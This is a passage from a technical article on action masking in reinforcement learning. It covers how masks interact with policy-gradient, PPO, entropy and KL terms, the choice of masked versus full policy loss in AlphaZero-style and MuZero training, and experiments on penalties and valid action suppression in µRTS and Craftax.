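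Each state has one invalid action, one good action with a return of 1 and one bad action with a return of 0. Zabounidis and colleagues show that the expected gradient for an action's logit is the action's probability times its advantage. The same formula holds for the masked policy, using the masked probability and masked advantage. At the start, the good and bad actions each have a masked probability of 0.5, and their advantages are 0.5 and −0.5, so their gradients are 0.25 and −0.25. The table shows the logits after one update from both states, with a learning rate of 1.

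| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Valid mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 0.05 (good) | −0.25 (bad) | 0.20 (invalid) | 0.60 |
| State B | −0.05 (bad) | −0.20 (invalid) | 0.25 (good) | 0.73 |

The masked policy now prefers the good action in both states. But in state A, the invalid action has the highest of the three logits. It received no gradient there and rose only because the same action was good in state B. The action that is invalid in B has the lowest logit there, but only because it was bad in A. The valid mass, which began at 0.67 in both states, has therefore fallen in A and risen in B.

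More training widens the gap. After about 345 updates, the logits are 1, −5 and 4 in state A and −1, −4 and 5 in state B. The masked policy picks the good action 99.8% of the time in both states. Without the mask, the agent would pick the invalid action about 95% of the time in state A and about once in 8,000 choices in state B. Someone who tested only state B would conclude that the network had learned the rule.

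Valid mass can also rise without any sharing. Suppose the features of A and B had a dot product of zero. When the masked policy reached the same 99.8%, the logits in A would be 3, −3 and 0. The valid mass would be 0.95 because the good action's logit had risen, even though the invalid action's logit had never moved. Raising valid mass this way is harder in chess, where there are thousands of illegal moves. If 4,642 illegal logits stayed at 0, a single legal move would need a logit of about 11.4 to bring the valid mass to 0.95.

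Training a real network also changes its features, so two states' features can become more or less alike. Zabounidis and colleagues note that a mask gives the feature layers no signal to separate states where an action is valid from states where it is invalid. Those layers may still learn to separate them if the difference helps predict returns or choose among valid actions.

### The other terms in the loss

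The loss usually has other terms that depend on the action probabilities, and they have to use the masked policy too. Huang and Ontañón trained their agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far each update moves the policy. PPO divides an action's new probability by its probability when the agent chose it, and stops rewarding changes that take this ratio outside a set range (0.8 to 1.2 in their experiments).

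The ratio should be 1 before the first update. If the program samples from the masked policy but recomputes the probability without the mask, the ratio starts at the valid mass instead, which is 0.0064 in the chess position with equal logits. PPO would then multiply the gradient from good moves by that ratio and get no gradient from bad ones, because their ratio is already below 0.8. *Novel Multi-Agent Action Masked Deep Reinforcement Learning for General Industrial Assembly Lines* (2025) describes a PPO program that avoids the mismatch by using the masked, rescaled probabilities in both sampling and the loss.

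Many programs also add an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability over several actions so that the agent keeps exploring. Entropy is $H(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a) \log \pi(a)$, and Huang and Ontañón gave the bonus a weight of 0.01. The entropy of the unmasked policy splits into three parts:

$$H(\pi) = h(v) + v\,H(\pi^m) + (1 - v)\,H(\pi^{\text{inv}}).$$

Here $h(v)$ is the entropy of the split between valid and invalid actions, and $\pi^{\text{inv}}$ is the policy restricted to invalid actions. Only the middle term measures exploration possible under a mask. Suppose a chess network puts half its probability on one of 30 legal moves and spreads the other half evenly over the 4,642 illegal ones. Its unmasked entropy is 4.9, but under the mask it always plays the same move. A network that chooses uniformly among the 30 legal moves has an entropy of only 3.4, so an entropy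 bonus computed without the mask would be larger for the network that always plays the same move.

An entropy bonus computed from the unmasked policy would also train the invalid logits, and in the wrong direction. By Zabounidis and colleagues' formula, the bonus raises an action's logit whenever the action's probability is below $e^{-H(\pi)}$, whether or not the action is valid. Unmasked entropy is highest when all 4,672 outputs are equally likely, so the bonus pulls the total probability of valid actions towards 0.64%. If the bonus is computed from the masked policy, it gives the invalid logits no gradient.

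The same care applies to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which some PPO programs use to measure or penalise the change between successive policies:

$$D(\pi_{\text{old}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{new}}) = \sum_a \pi_{\text{old}}(a) \log \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{new}}(a)}.$$

If the old policy is unmasked and the new one is masked, the divergence is infinite, because the new policy gives zero probability to actions the old one could choose. In the forum thread *Does KL loss make sense when using action masking in PPO?*, a user of the RLlib library reported that the divergence and the total loss had become infinite, and couldn't tell which of the two policies the update used. Such a mismatch would explain the infinite values, but nobody in the thread confirmed the cause.

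Leaving both policies unmasked keeps the divergence finite but makes it a poor measure of how much the agent's play has changed. The divergence splits into three parts, as the entropy does, and changes among the valid actions count in proportion to the old policy's valid mass. If that mass is 0.01, a large change in how the agent plays contributes a hundredth of its true size. Drift among the invalid logits counts almost in full, so a penalty on the divergence could hold back an update that barely affects the agent's play.

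## Illegal moves in the training loss of AlphaZero-style networks

AlphaZero's search visits only legal moves, so the program never finds out what an illegal move would cost. Its network can still learn to score illegal moves low, because it learns by copying the search. After each search, the program records the share of visits that each move received, written here as $\rho_a$. Silver and colleagues train the network to minimise

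$$(z - \hat{z})^2 - \sum_a \rho_a \log p_a + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The first term is the squared error in the network's prediction $\hat{z}$ of the game's result $z$, and the last term discourages large weights. The middle term, the policy loss, is a cross-entropy that is smallest when the network's move probabilities $p_a$ equal the visit shares.

### Two places for the mask

An illegal move has a visit share of zero, so its own term drops out of the sum and it can affect the policy loss only through the denominator of the softmax. The full loss includes it there by computing $p_a$ with a softmax over all moves, while the masked loss excludes it by using a softmax over the legal moves only. The designer's choice between the two applies only to training, because the program masks illegal moves during the search either way.

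In both cases the gradient on a logit is the predicted probability minus the target:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial l_b} = p_b - \rho_b.$$

Training lowers a logit when its gradient is positive. Under the full loss, the gradient for an illegal move's logit equals the move's predicted probability, which is always positive, so every position in which the move is illegal pushes its logit down. Under the masked loss, this gradient is zero.

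By the valid-mass identity, and because the visit shares of the legal moves add up to 1, the two losses differ by one term:

$$L_{\text{full}} = L_{\text{masked}} - \log v(s).$$

The full loss therefore always favors a higher valid mass. The valid-mass term has a constant weight of 1 here, whereas in a policy gradient its weight is the return or the advantage, and a negative weight reverses the term's effect.

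The four actions from earlier have logits of 2, 1, 3 and −1, and the third is illegal. Suppose the search makes 800 visits and divides them 480, 240 and 80 among the legal moves.

| | Move 1 | Move 2 | Move 3 (illegal) | Move 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0 | 0.100 |
| Prediction, full softmax | 0.242 | 0.089 | 0.657 | 0.012 |
| Gradient, full loss | −0.358 | −0.211 | 0.657 | −0.088 |
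| Prediction, masked softmax | 0.705 | 0.259 | 0 | 0.035 |
| Gradient, masked loss | 0.105 | −0.041 | 0 | −0.065 |

The full loss is 2.02 and the masked loss is 0.95. The difference of 1.07 equals −log 0.343, where 0.343 is the valid mass. One update of the logits with a learning rate of 1 raises the valid mass to 0.58 under the full loss but lowers it to 0.33 under the masked loss. The masked loss lowers the first move's logit because the move's 0.705 share among the legal moves is too high, but the full loss raises it, which takes probability away from the illegal move.

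At the start of training, most of the full loss comes from probability on illegal moves. A chess network that gives all 4,672 outputs the same probability has a full loss of log 4,672, or 8.45. With 30 legal moves, its masked loss is log 30, or 3.40, so the remaining 5.05, about 60% of the full loss, comes from probability on illegal moves. When the valid mass reaches 0.99, that part of the loss is down to 0.01.

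The full loss doesn't separate illegal moves from bad ones, though. A search of 800 simulations can leave some legal moves unvisited, and their targets are also zero. If an illegal move and an unvisited legal move have the same predicted probability, their logits get the same gradient. The full loss trains the network to predict how often the search will visit each move, which depends only partly on legality. Under the masked loss, the unvisited legal move still loses probability, but the illegal move's logit gets no gradient, so an illegal move can easily end up with a higher logit than a legal blunder.

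### What the AlphaZero paper leaves open

Silver and colleagues don't specify which of the two losses they used. Their one sentence on masking follows a description of the network's outputs and doesn't mention training. Their descriptions of the chess outputs suggest different answers. In the text, they describe the outputs as a distribution over 4,672 possible moves, but in a table caption they call them a distribution over legal moves.

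The full loss is the more natural reading, because $p$ in the loss formula is the direct output of a network that receives the position but no list of legal moves. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019), which introduced MuZero, also describes AlphaZero as using the legal moves to mask the probabilities "produced by the network" throughout the search tree, which places the mask after the network's output. Neither this paper nor the AlphaZero paper rules out a second mask in the training code.

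### The developers' debate

People who built their own versions of AlphaZero had to choose whether to include illegal moves in the training loss. Rosemarin (2018), in *Learning to favor legal moves*, asked the developers of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program modelled on AlphaZero, whether training raised the total probability of legal moves or only improved their order. Alexander Lyashuk replied that the project trained the probability of illegal moves towards zero, and that it became so low that the network would mostly avoid them even without the mask. A loss that includes illegal moves should have this effect, but Lyashuk gave no figures. His reply describes Leela's training in May 2018, and later Leela networks may have used a different loss.

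Others in the thread disagreed about what AlphaZero did. Trevor G was certain that it used the full loss and pointed to the logarithm in the paper's formula, but the masked loss has the same logarithm. Harry M, who had talked to someone at DeepMind, believed that the network shouldn't consider illegal moves and called training on them wasteful. Trevor G answered that the full loss takes less arithmetic, and that the masked loss would also require the training data to record which moves were legal. Hanamuke replied that training on illegal moves wasted the network's capacity to learn, not computing time.

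The open-source program alpha-zero-general, which plays Othello and other games, trained its network's output for invalid moves towards zero. Timeroot (2018) argued in *Policy network penalized incorrectly on invalid moves* that this made the output for a move reflect how often the move was legal as well as how good it was.

This wouldn't matter for a perfect network, which would recognise from the board when a move was legal and score it accordingly, but it can matter for an imperfect one. Suppose each output has a bias, a constant that the network adds to the move's logit in every position. Under the full loss, and ignoring the penalty on large weights, the bias settles where the move's average predicted probability equals its average target over all positions. If a move is legal in one position in 1,000 and gets half the visits when it is, its average target is 0.0005. With the other logits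 fixed, the rest of the network has to raise the move's logit by about 7.6 to predict 0.5 when the move is legal. If it raises the logit by less, the move scores too low relative to other legal moves, so the mask doesn't repair the error and the search explores the move too little. Under the masked loss, only positions where the move is legal affect the bias, and the move's average target there is 0.5. So Timeroot's complaint is correct in principle, and the effect resembles the suppression of rarely valid actions in policy gradient training.

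Trevor G pointed out that the masked loss could make the output for a rarely legal move noisy when the move does become legal. While the move is illegal, its logit gets no correction but still shifts as training changes the network's shared weights. The full loss instead tends to make rare moves too unlikely.

Trevor G also noted that the penalty on large weights still applies when a move is illegal. In AlphaZero's layout, 2,814 of the chess outputs represent moves that are never legal, so the masked loss never gives their logits a gradient. If each output has its own weights, as in the fully connected last layer that Schrittwieser and colleagues describe, the penalty shrinks those weights until the logits are close to 0 in every position. The full loss would instead push these logits far below those of legal moves. A researcher with such a network's weights could probably tell from these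 outputs alone which loss its developers used.

A different objection concerned the claim that AlphaZero-style programs learn chess from nothing. Whittington (2018), in *Policy training in Alpha Zero, LC0*, a thread on the computer chess forum TalkChess, argued that zeros on the illegal moves give the network information about how pieces move through its training targets, although its inputs contain only where the pieces stand. This fairly describes the full loss. The masked loss passes on less of this information, but still some, because every move with a positive visit share is legal. Silver and colleagues list perfect knowledge of the rules among AlphaZero's inputs, use it in the search and in the design of the move outputs, and never claimed to withhold it from the program as a whole.

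### Does the choice affect playing strength?

Timeroot reported that a private copy of alpha-zero-general with the masked loss seemed to learn "several times faster", but gave no measurements. If Timeroot judged this by the training loss, some of the apparent speedup was not real, because the masked loss is lower by −log v(s) for the same network, where v(s) is the total probability the network gives to legal moves. The loss of an untrained chess network would fall from 8.45 to 3.40 without any change in its play.

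The fix was also easy to get wrong. Timeroot first proposed setting the log-probabilities of invalid moves to zero after the softmax, then noticed that this does not change the loss, because the targets for those moves are already zero. The program has to exclude the moves before it normalises the probabilities. A later version from Timeroot rescaled the probabilities but left out the final logarithm. A user who applied the fix got a slightly negative loss, which is impossible for a cross-entropy. Subtracting 1,000 from the logits of invalid moves before the softmax solved the problem.

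Several users asked for confirmation that the change sped up learning, but nobody in the thread posted a test of this. In 2021, the user cestpasphoto compared subtracting 1,000 from the invalid logits with replacing them by −100,000,000, and found slightly better results and about 5% faster training with the replacement. Both are versions of the masked loss, and with logits of ordinary size they produce the same probabilities and gradients, so the difference in results was probably chance. A pull request, *Network not punished for illegal moves*, added the masked loss to one Othello version of the program and included a request for someone to confirm that it was correct. It was still open in June 2024.

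The only direct comparison of strength in chess comes from trulses, a developer who replied to Whittington on TalkChess. Trulses had trained networks with both losses and seen "no discernible difference in strength". In both cases, the first layer contained filters that computed attack maps, which mark the squares that pieces attack. The masked network had evidently learned something about how pieces move without any gradient on its illegal logits, perhaps because attacks matter for judging a position. Trulses reported no game counts or margin of error, so a small difference in strength could have gone unnoticed.

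Trevor G tried both losses on Othello and Connect Four. He found some evidence that training illegal moves towards zero helps a network learn about the board, and some evidence that masking removes a bias. He warned that these results might not apply to Leela, because his experiments didn't use search to generate training games.

None of these developers published a controlled comparison of the losses. Such a comparison would require training several networks with each loss, using the same architecture and search settings, then measuring their playing strength in matches and their valid mass on a common set of positions. Training on a fixed set of games first would separate the loss's direct effect from its effect on the games the program later generates.

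### When the search visits an illegal move

The two losses also behave differently when there is a bug. In *AlphaZero+MCTS*, the user bubble-07 (2023) reported an infinite policy loss in an AlphaZero implementation that masks the logits inside the loss. In one example, the search had given 55% of its visits to an action that the mask marked as invalid. This makes the loss infinite because the masked softmax gives the action a probability of zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

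The problem had two causes. An edit by bubble-07 had made the program use the previous state's legal actions, and the search code assumed that all values were positive, so negative rewards led it to choose invalid actions. The full loss would have stayed finite, and the program would have kept training the network towards invalid actions.

The maintainer also had to remove label smoothing, a common technique that moves a little of the target probability from the correct answers to all the others. If a chess program spread 10% of the target probability over all 4,672 outputs, illegal moves would get 9.9% in a position with 30 legal moves. If masking set the logits of those illegal moves to −100,000,000, the policy loss would be close to 10 million.

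### MuZero's reliance on learned legality

MuZero searches without code for the game's rules. Schrittwieser and colleagues mask illegal moves only at the root of the search tree, which is the current position on the board, so deeper in the tree MuZero relies on its network to avoid them. One part of the network turns the current position into a hidden state, a block of numbers with no prescribed meaning. A second part computes the next hidden state from the current one and a possible move, and a third predicts move probabilities and a value from each hidden state.

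*Pseudocode for Stochastic MuZero* (Mononofu, 2022) gives DeepMind's outline of a later version of MuZero for games with chance, which works the same way. One function keeps only the legal actions at the root and rescales their probabilities. Below the root, the search adds a branch for every action in the network's output.

Schrittwieser and colleagues justify this by saying that the network "rapidly learns not to predict actions that never occur" in its training games. Their explanation fits the full loss. The root mask keeps illegal moves out of the visit shares, so their targets are zero and the full loss lowers their logits. A masked loss would not lower them directly. MuZero is also trained this way below the root, because it learns to predict the visit shares for the current position and for five further steps along the moves actually played.

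Read literally, the claim covers only moves that never occur in any game, such as those that lead off the board. The search must also avoid moves that are legal in other positions but illegal in the current one. In a chess position with 30 legal moves, about 1,800 of the 4,642 illegal moves are of this kind. Training also follows only legal moves from one hidden state to the next. If the search tries an illegal move, it reaches a hidden state unlike any in training, and nothing constrains the value the network predicts there.

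The paper's evidence is playing strength. MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. In Go, it also kept pace with a search using AlphaZero's perfect rules when both ran for up to 10 seconds a move, about 100 times longer than in training. These results make it unlikely that illegal moves seriously harmed the search, but Schrittwieser and colleagues don't report how much probability the network gave those moves. The longer searches also tested legality in an easy case, because most illegal moves in Go place a stone on an occupied point.

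Strong play doesn't require a valid mass close to 1. MuZero's search, like AlphaZero's, scores each move by its estimated value plus an exploration bonus. Values run from 0 to 1, and an unvisited move starts at 0. With the MuZero paper's constants, after 800 visits to a position, an unvisited move's bonus is about 36.5 times its probability. If the best legal move scores 0.5, the search will visit an illegal move only if its probability is at least 1.4%. A network could spread half its probability evenly over 4,642 illegal chess moves, about 0.01% each, and the search would visit none of them. The main drawback would be that the legal moves got only half the bonus they should.

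Illegal moves get into the tree in practice. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) shows a search tree from a model trained on Gomoku, in which players try to get five stones in a row. The tree includes a stone placed on an occupied point and moves made after the game has ended. Such moves take up a larger share of the tree near the end of a game and in larger searches, such as those with 1,600 simulations, because the search runs out of valid moves to explore. They seem to do little harm, since the predicted values still clearly indicate the result past the end of the game. MuZero's training encourages this by treating a finished game as a state that never changes. The training does nothing similar for positions that follow a move onto an occupied point, and the search avoids those positions only because the move has a low probability.

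## Training without a mask: penalties and suppressed valid actions

MuZero can do without a mask deeper in its search because its training games come from masked play. An agent trained without a mask has to discover the valid actions by trial and error, which can fail completely when the action list is large. This is partly because the agent rarely tries a valid action, and partly because learning to avoid an action where it is invalid also makes the agent less likely to use it where it is valid.

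### The harvesting experiment

Huang and Ontañón trained agents to gather resources in µRTS. The agent controls a base and a worker that starts near the resources. It earns a reward of 1 when the worker harvests a load and 1 when it returns the load to the base. Episodes last at most 200 steps. Huang and Ontañón used maps of four sizes, from 4 × 4 to 24 × 24. They trained each kind of agent with PPO four times, using a different random seed each time, for 500,000 steps per run.

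A command in this task has eight components: the unit to command, the type of action, five parameters such as the direction to move in, and the unit to attack. The first component has one option for every square of the map, but usually only the base and the worker can take commands. An agent that picks a square at random therefore finds a valid unit with probability 0.125 on the smallest map and 0.0034 on the largest. The mask covered only the first and last components, so a masked agent could still tell its worker to harvest from an empty square and had to learn by trial and error to avoid doing so.

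The table shows the return, averaged over the last ten episodes and the four seeds, for the masked agents and for agents trained with each of the four penalties.

| | 4 × 4 | 10 × 10 | 16 × 16 | 24 × 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | 40.00 | 40.00 | 40.00 | 40.00 |
| Penalty 0 | 30.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Penalty −0.01 | 40.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Penalty −0.1 | 30.00 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
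| Penalty −1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 |

A return of 40 corresponds to 20 loads harvested and delivered. The masked agents reached this return on every map, after 8.7% of training on the smallest and 18.4% on the largest. Without a mask, only one of the 16 combinations of penalty and map reached it: a penalty of −0.01 on the 4 × 4 map. On the larger maps, no penalty produced an average return above 1, which corresponds to a single harvest per episode.

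Huang and Ontañón emphasise that penalised agents sometimes struggle to find even their first reward. The unmasked agents took between 0.4% and 3.4% of training to find it, while the masked agents took less than 0.1%. (The paper's text gives 3.43% for the penalty of −0.01 on the 10 × 10 map, but its table lists that figure for the penalty of −1 and 1.57% for −0.01.) But even the slowest of these agents had more than 96% of their training left after the first reward, and they still failed to learn from it. So a late first reward can't be the main problem.

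A rough calculation suggests why the agent struggles to learn without a mask. Suppose the worker stands next to a resource and the agent chooses at random. On the 24 × 24 map, it has to pick the worker's square out of 576, "harvest" out of six action types and the right direction out of four. It succeeds about once in 13,824 steps, or about 36 times in the whole of training. With the mask, it chooses between two units instead of 576 squares, so it succeeds about once in 48 steps, or more than 10,000 times. The unmasked agent's rewards are so rare that the updates between them can easily undo what it learned from the last one.

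### What the penalties taught

The penalties worked in one respect, since they usually taught agents not to command a unit that wasn't there. Huang and Ontañón found that agents averaged at most 0.02 such attempts per episode in 11 of the 12 combinations of map size and negative penalty. The exception was the penalty of −1 on the largest map, where the average was 49.7. That is close to a quarter of the 200 steps in an episode, so perhaps one of the four agents made the mistake at almost every step and the others never did. With a penalty of zero, the agents on the three larger maps chose an empty square or somebody else's unit in more than 185 of the 200 steps.

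Most of the penalised agents chose a valid unit at every step and harvested almost nothing. An agent can easily do this by always selecting the base, which never moves, and telling it to do nothing. Huang and Ontañón don't report whether the agents did so, but an agent that did would never make an invalid choice, even if it couldn't recognise a valid move anywhere else on the map. A low count of invalid actions is therefore weak evidence that a penalised agent has learned the rules.

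The largest penalty, −1, gave the worst or tied-for-worst results on every map. On the 4 × 4 map, an agent that chooses at random picks an invalid unit in about 175 of 200 steps. At −1 each, the penalties total −175 per episode, while harvesting and delivering 20 loads adds 40 points. At −0.01 each, they total −1.75, so the reward for harvesting is still large by comparison.

In theory, a larger penalty brings the agent's behavior closer to what a mask would produce. *VAM* (2026), a chess study, applies a fixed penalty and ends the attempt when the agent picks a move outside the mask. It describes a finite penalty as a soft constraint and an infinite one as equivalent to a hard mask, because the optimal policy then gives no probability to moves outside the mask. But the agent still has to find that policy. In µRTS, invalid actions waste steps that the agent could spend harvesting, so it has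 a reason to avoid them even without a penalty. Raising the penalty barely changes the best policy, but it makes nearly everything the agent tries early in training score very poorly.

Reboul and colleagues call penalties "fundamentally flawed" as a way to learn which actions are valid. An action's validity in a given state doesn't change, so one attempt is enough to learn it, and there's no reason to repeat a known violation. But a penalty combines this information with the rest of the reward, which can vary by chance, so the agent has to average over many attempts to estimate the total.

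They show that an agent could make very few mistakes if it kept the two signals apart. In their model, each attempt reveals an exact score whose sign shows whether the action was valid. The score is a linear function of $d$ known features, so every attempt that isn't redundant determines one more of $d$ unknown numbers. An algorithm that never takes an action it could have known was invalid therefore makes at most $d$ mistakes. They also construct a task, a row of doors of which only one opens, where no algorithm can avoid a number of mistakes roughly proportional to $d$. Games rarely provide such a score, and the rules of chess aren't linear in any obvious set of features, so the result is best read as a measure of how wasteful penalties are. On the 10 × 10 map, an agent choosing at random would pick an invalid unit about 490,000 times in 500,000 steps, even though there are only 100 squares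 to learn about.

### Earlier comparisons

Huang and Ontañón cite two earlier projects as evidence that masking can affect performance, though neither tested how its effect changes as the number of invalid actions grows. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe Tencent's agent for one-on-one matches in the battle game Honor of Kings. Its mask rules out walking into obstacles, using skills that are still recharging, acting while an enemy's skill has disabled the hero, and breaking restrictions specific to a hero or item. They based these rules on experienced players' knowledge and added the mask to make training more efficient by reducing the actions the agent had to explore. The system ran on 600,000 processor cores and 1,064 graphics cards, so unnecessary exploration would have wasted a lot of computing power.

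*Action Space Shaping in Deep Reinforcement Learning* compared masked and unmasked agents on four StarCraft II mini-games, where an unavailable action does nothing. The mask was crucial in *BuildMarines*, where the agent must set up soldier production, and helped considerably in *CollectMineralsAndGas*, where the agent builds an economy. It made no difference in *CollectMineralShards*, a navigation task with two Marines, or in *DefeatRoaches*, a battle. *Gym-μRTS* suggests that the effect was smaller in StarCraft II than in µRTS because the StarCraft II mask covered only the action type.

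That may explain the difference between the two games, but the same kind of mask also had very different effects within StarCraft II, perhaps because of the order in which actions become available. In the navigation task and the battle, an agent can use the actions it needs from the first step. In *BuildMarines*, it can't train a Marine until it has built a barracks, so the most important action is unavailable early in the game, and an agent without a mask keeps trying it and getting nothing.

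The same paper isolates the effect of useless actions by adding "bogus" actions, which never did anything, to a simple goal-reaching task. As their number grew, learning suffered when the agent chose from one long list, but held up well when each button was a separate choice. An agent loses nothing by giving up on an action that never works, but an action that usually fails and occasionally matters is a harder case.

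### How a valid action loses its probability

Zabounidis and colleagues analyse this case in a paper for the 2026 Reinforcement Learning Conference and call the effect valid action suppression. For example, an agent exploring a maze might be able to try "open door" at any time. The corridors have no doors, so each attempt there wastes a step and lowers the action's logit. The network uses the same weights in every state, so the logit also falls in front of doors, including those the agent has never reached.

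Their Theorem 1 puts a limit on the probability of such an action. It concerns an action $a$ and a state $s^*$ in which $a$ is valid but which the agent hasn't visited. The logits have the form $l_a(s) = \phi(s)^\top w_a$, as before, and all $n$ actions start with the same logit. The theorem has two conditions:

1. Action $a$ is invalid in every state the agent visits, and in each of them its expected return is lower than that of the best valid action by some margin.
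2. The features of $s^*$ point in broadly the same direction as those of the visited states.

From the first condition it follows that $a$ has a negative advantage in every visited state. Since the expected gradient on a logit is the action's probability times its advantage, each update moves the weights of $a$ by

$$\Delta w_a = -\eta\, \mathbb{E}_s\left[c(s)\,\phi(s)\right], \qquad c(s) = \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\lvert A_\pi(s,a) \rvert,$$

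where $\eta$ is the learning rate and the average runs over the visited states. The logit of $a$ in the unvisited state then changes by $-\kappa$, where

$$\kappa = \eta\, \phi(s^*)^\top\, \mathbb{E}_s\left[c(s)\,\phi(s)\right].$$

The second condition holds exactly when $\kappa$ is positive at every update. This is easy to satisfy because many networks use rectified linear units in their last hidden layer. These units never output a negative number, so the dot product of two states' features is positive unless the states have no active unit in common, in which case it is zero.

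A lower logit doesn't guarantee a lower probability, because the other logits could fall as well. The next step of the proof rules this out. Weighted by the policy's probabilities, the advantages in a state add up to zero, so the updates to the weights of all $n$ actions add up to zero too, and so do the changes in their logits at $s^*$. Write $\sigma_b$ for the total change in the logit of action $b$ after $T$ updates. These changes average zero, and because the exponential function is convex, the average of $\exp(\sigma_b)$ is then at least 1. The denominator of the softmax, after dividing out the common starting value, is therefore at least $n$. With $K_T$ for the sum of all the $\kappa$ so far, the result is

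$$\pi_T(a \mid s^*) = \frac{e^{-K_T}}{\sum_b e^{\sigma_b}} \le \frac{e^{-K_T}}{n}.$$

With 43 actions, the probability starts at 1/43, or about 0.023. For the bound to reach 0.0001, $K_T$ has to be about ln(0.023/0.0001), or 5.4.

This suppression doesn't require a penalty. An invalid action only has to be worse than the best valid one, and wasting a step is enough for that. A penalty speeds up the suppression by making the invalid action's advantage more negative. A mask stops the suppression because a masked action gets no gradient in the states where it is invalid.

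### How fast, and how far

Zabounidis and colleagues state in their abstract that the probability decays exponentially in the number of gradient steps, but the bound is exponential in $K_T$, not in the number of steps. Each update increases $K_T$ in proportion to the probability of $a$ in the visited states. That probability is also falling, so the increases get smaller.

Suppose $s^*$ has the same features as the visited states, with a length of 1, and the learning rate times the size of the advantage is 0.1. The first update adds 0.1/43 to $K_T$. Later additions shrink with the probability, so $K_T$ takes at least 100,000 updates to reach 5.4, compared with about 2,300 if every update added as much as the first. The bound then falls roughly in proportion to one over the number of updates. Exponential decay in the number of steps requires that $\kappa$ not shrink. The Adam optimiser might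 prevent this shrinkage in practice, since it rescales each parameter's updates by their recent size, but plain gradient ascent, which the theorem assumes, does not.

An entropy bonus works against suppression. With a bonus of weight $\beta$, the expected gradient on the logit becomes

$$\pi_\theta(a \mid s)\left[A_\pi(s,a) - \beta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) - \beta H(\pi_\theta)\right].$$

As the probability falls, the middle term grows without limit, while the advantage is bounded. Zabounidis and colleagues use this to derive a lower bound of $\exp(-r_{\max}/(\beta(1-\gamma)))$ on the probability, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward. With $\beta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, which they used for two of their three networks, and a largest reward of 1, the bound is $e^{-10{,}000}$, which is far too low to matter.

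Typical advantages are much smaller than the theoretical maximum, so the bonus takes effect sooner than this suggests. Suppose six of 43 actions are valid and about equally likely, and each invalid one has an advantage of −0.05. With $\beta = 0.01$, the bonus offsets the negative advantage when each invalid action has a probability of about 0.001. The agent then still tries the rare action occasionally, but it chooses one of the 37 invalid actions between 3% and 4% of the time. A larger bonus would preserve more of the rare action's probability but waste more steps.

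Entropy regularisation is also limited because the agent computes the bonus only in states it visits, so nothing directly raises a suppressed action's probability in a state it hasn't reached. The published abstract acknowledges this by calling the method "reactive rather than preventive". The floor describes what happens once the agent reaches that state and the probability is already very low.

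The theorem also assumes that training changes only the weights of the last layer, but in a real network it changes the features too. If the hidden layers learn to separate states with a door from states without one, the dot product between their features shrinks and the suppression weakens. The theorem describes how a valid action loses probability, but not how long the loss will last.

### The "descend" action in Craftax

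Zabounidis and colleagues looked for suppression in two exploration games. One of them, Craftax, is a survival game with nine floors, in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters. It has 43 actions, of which five to eight are valid in a typical state. An invalid action does nothing and carries no penalty. They followed the "descend" action most closely. It is valid only when the player stands on a ladder down and has killed at least eight monsters on the current floor. Without this action, the agent cannot leave the first floor.

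The other game, MiniHack Corridor-5, is a small navigation task with five rooms, 11 actions, including "open door", and a reward of 1 for reaching the stairs. By default, invalid actions that don't use up a turn receive a penalty of 0.01. The researchers trained each agent with PPO on four seeds, for a billion steps in Craftax and 200 million in MiniHack.

In Craftax, the unmasked agent's probability of choosing "descend" where it was valid fell from 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames. At that probability, an agent standing on the ladder would need more than 10,000 tries on average to go down. In the corridor task, the probability of choosing "open door" where it was valid fell from 0.09 to below 0.001. Masked agents kept both probabilities between about 0.5 and 1.

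The comparison somewhat favors the masked agent, which has only five to eight options and so would choose "descend" with a probability of 12% to 20% even if it had learned nothing. Early on, the unmasked agents chose a valid action in less than 15% of steps, about as often as random choice would. If they also put about 0.15 of their probability on valid actions when on the ladder, rescaling over those actions would raise the probability of "descend" from 0.0001 to roughly 0.0007, still far below the masked agent's starting probability. The drop is therefore much too large to come from the masked policy spreading its probability over fewer actions.

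The measurements also don't match the theorem's conditions exactly. The theorem covers states the agent has never visited, but the researchers could record the probability only in states it had reached. Once the agent is on a ladder, it can try the action and learn from the result, so the curves show suppression combined with any recovery that had begun. They fit the theorem's prediction of a steep fall but don't test the formula for $K_T$.

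### What the suppression costs

The unmasked agents recovered. In Craftax, the probability of "descend" stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million frames, then rose once the agent reached ladders often enough to learn the action's value. The table shows the average final returns. The hybrid network combines a transformer layer with another type of memory, the recurrent network has a simpler memory, and the plain network has none. Craftax-Classic is a version of Craftax with one floor and 17 actions.

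| Network | Game | Unmasked | Masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | Craftax | 43.9 | 45.6 |
| Recurrent | Craftax | 36.7 | 38.3 |
| Plain | Craftax | 26.9 | 30.4 |
| Hybrid | Craftax-Classic | 19.2 | 18.9 |
| Recurrent | Craftax-Classic | 19.8 | 20.4 |
| Plain | Craftax-Classic | 19.2 | 19.3 |

With the hybrid network, the unmasked agents' final return was 96% of the masked agents' in Craftax and slightly higher than theirs in Craftax-Classic. In the corridor task, masked and unmasked agents performed equally well, with returns of 0.9 to 1.0. The largest gap was in Craftax with the plain network, where the unmasked agents' final return was 12% lower than the masked agents'.

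Suppression may not fully explain even these gaps. The Craftax mask forbids stepping into lava, which kills the player, and allows sleep only when energy is low. A masked agent has this guidance at every step, while an unmasked agent has to learn about lava by dying in it. An unmasked agent that had learned the rules perfectly might still score a little lower.

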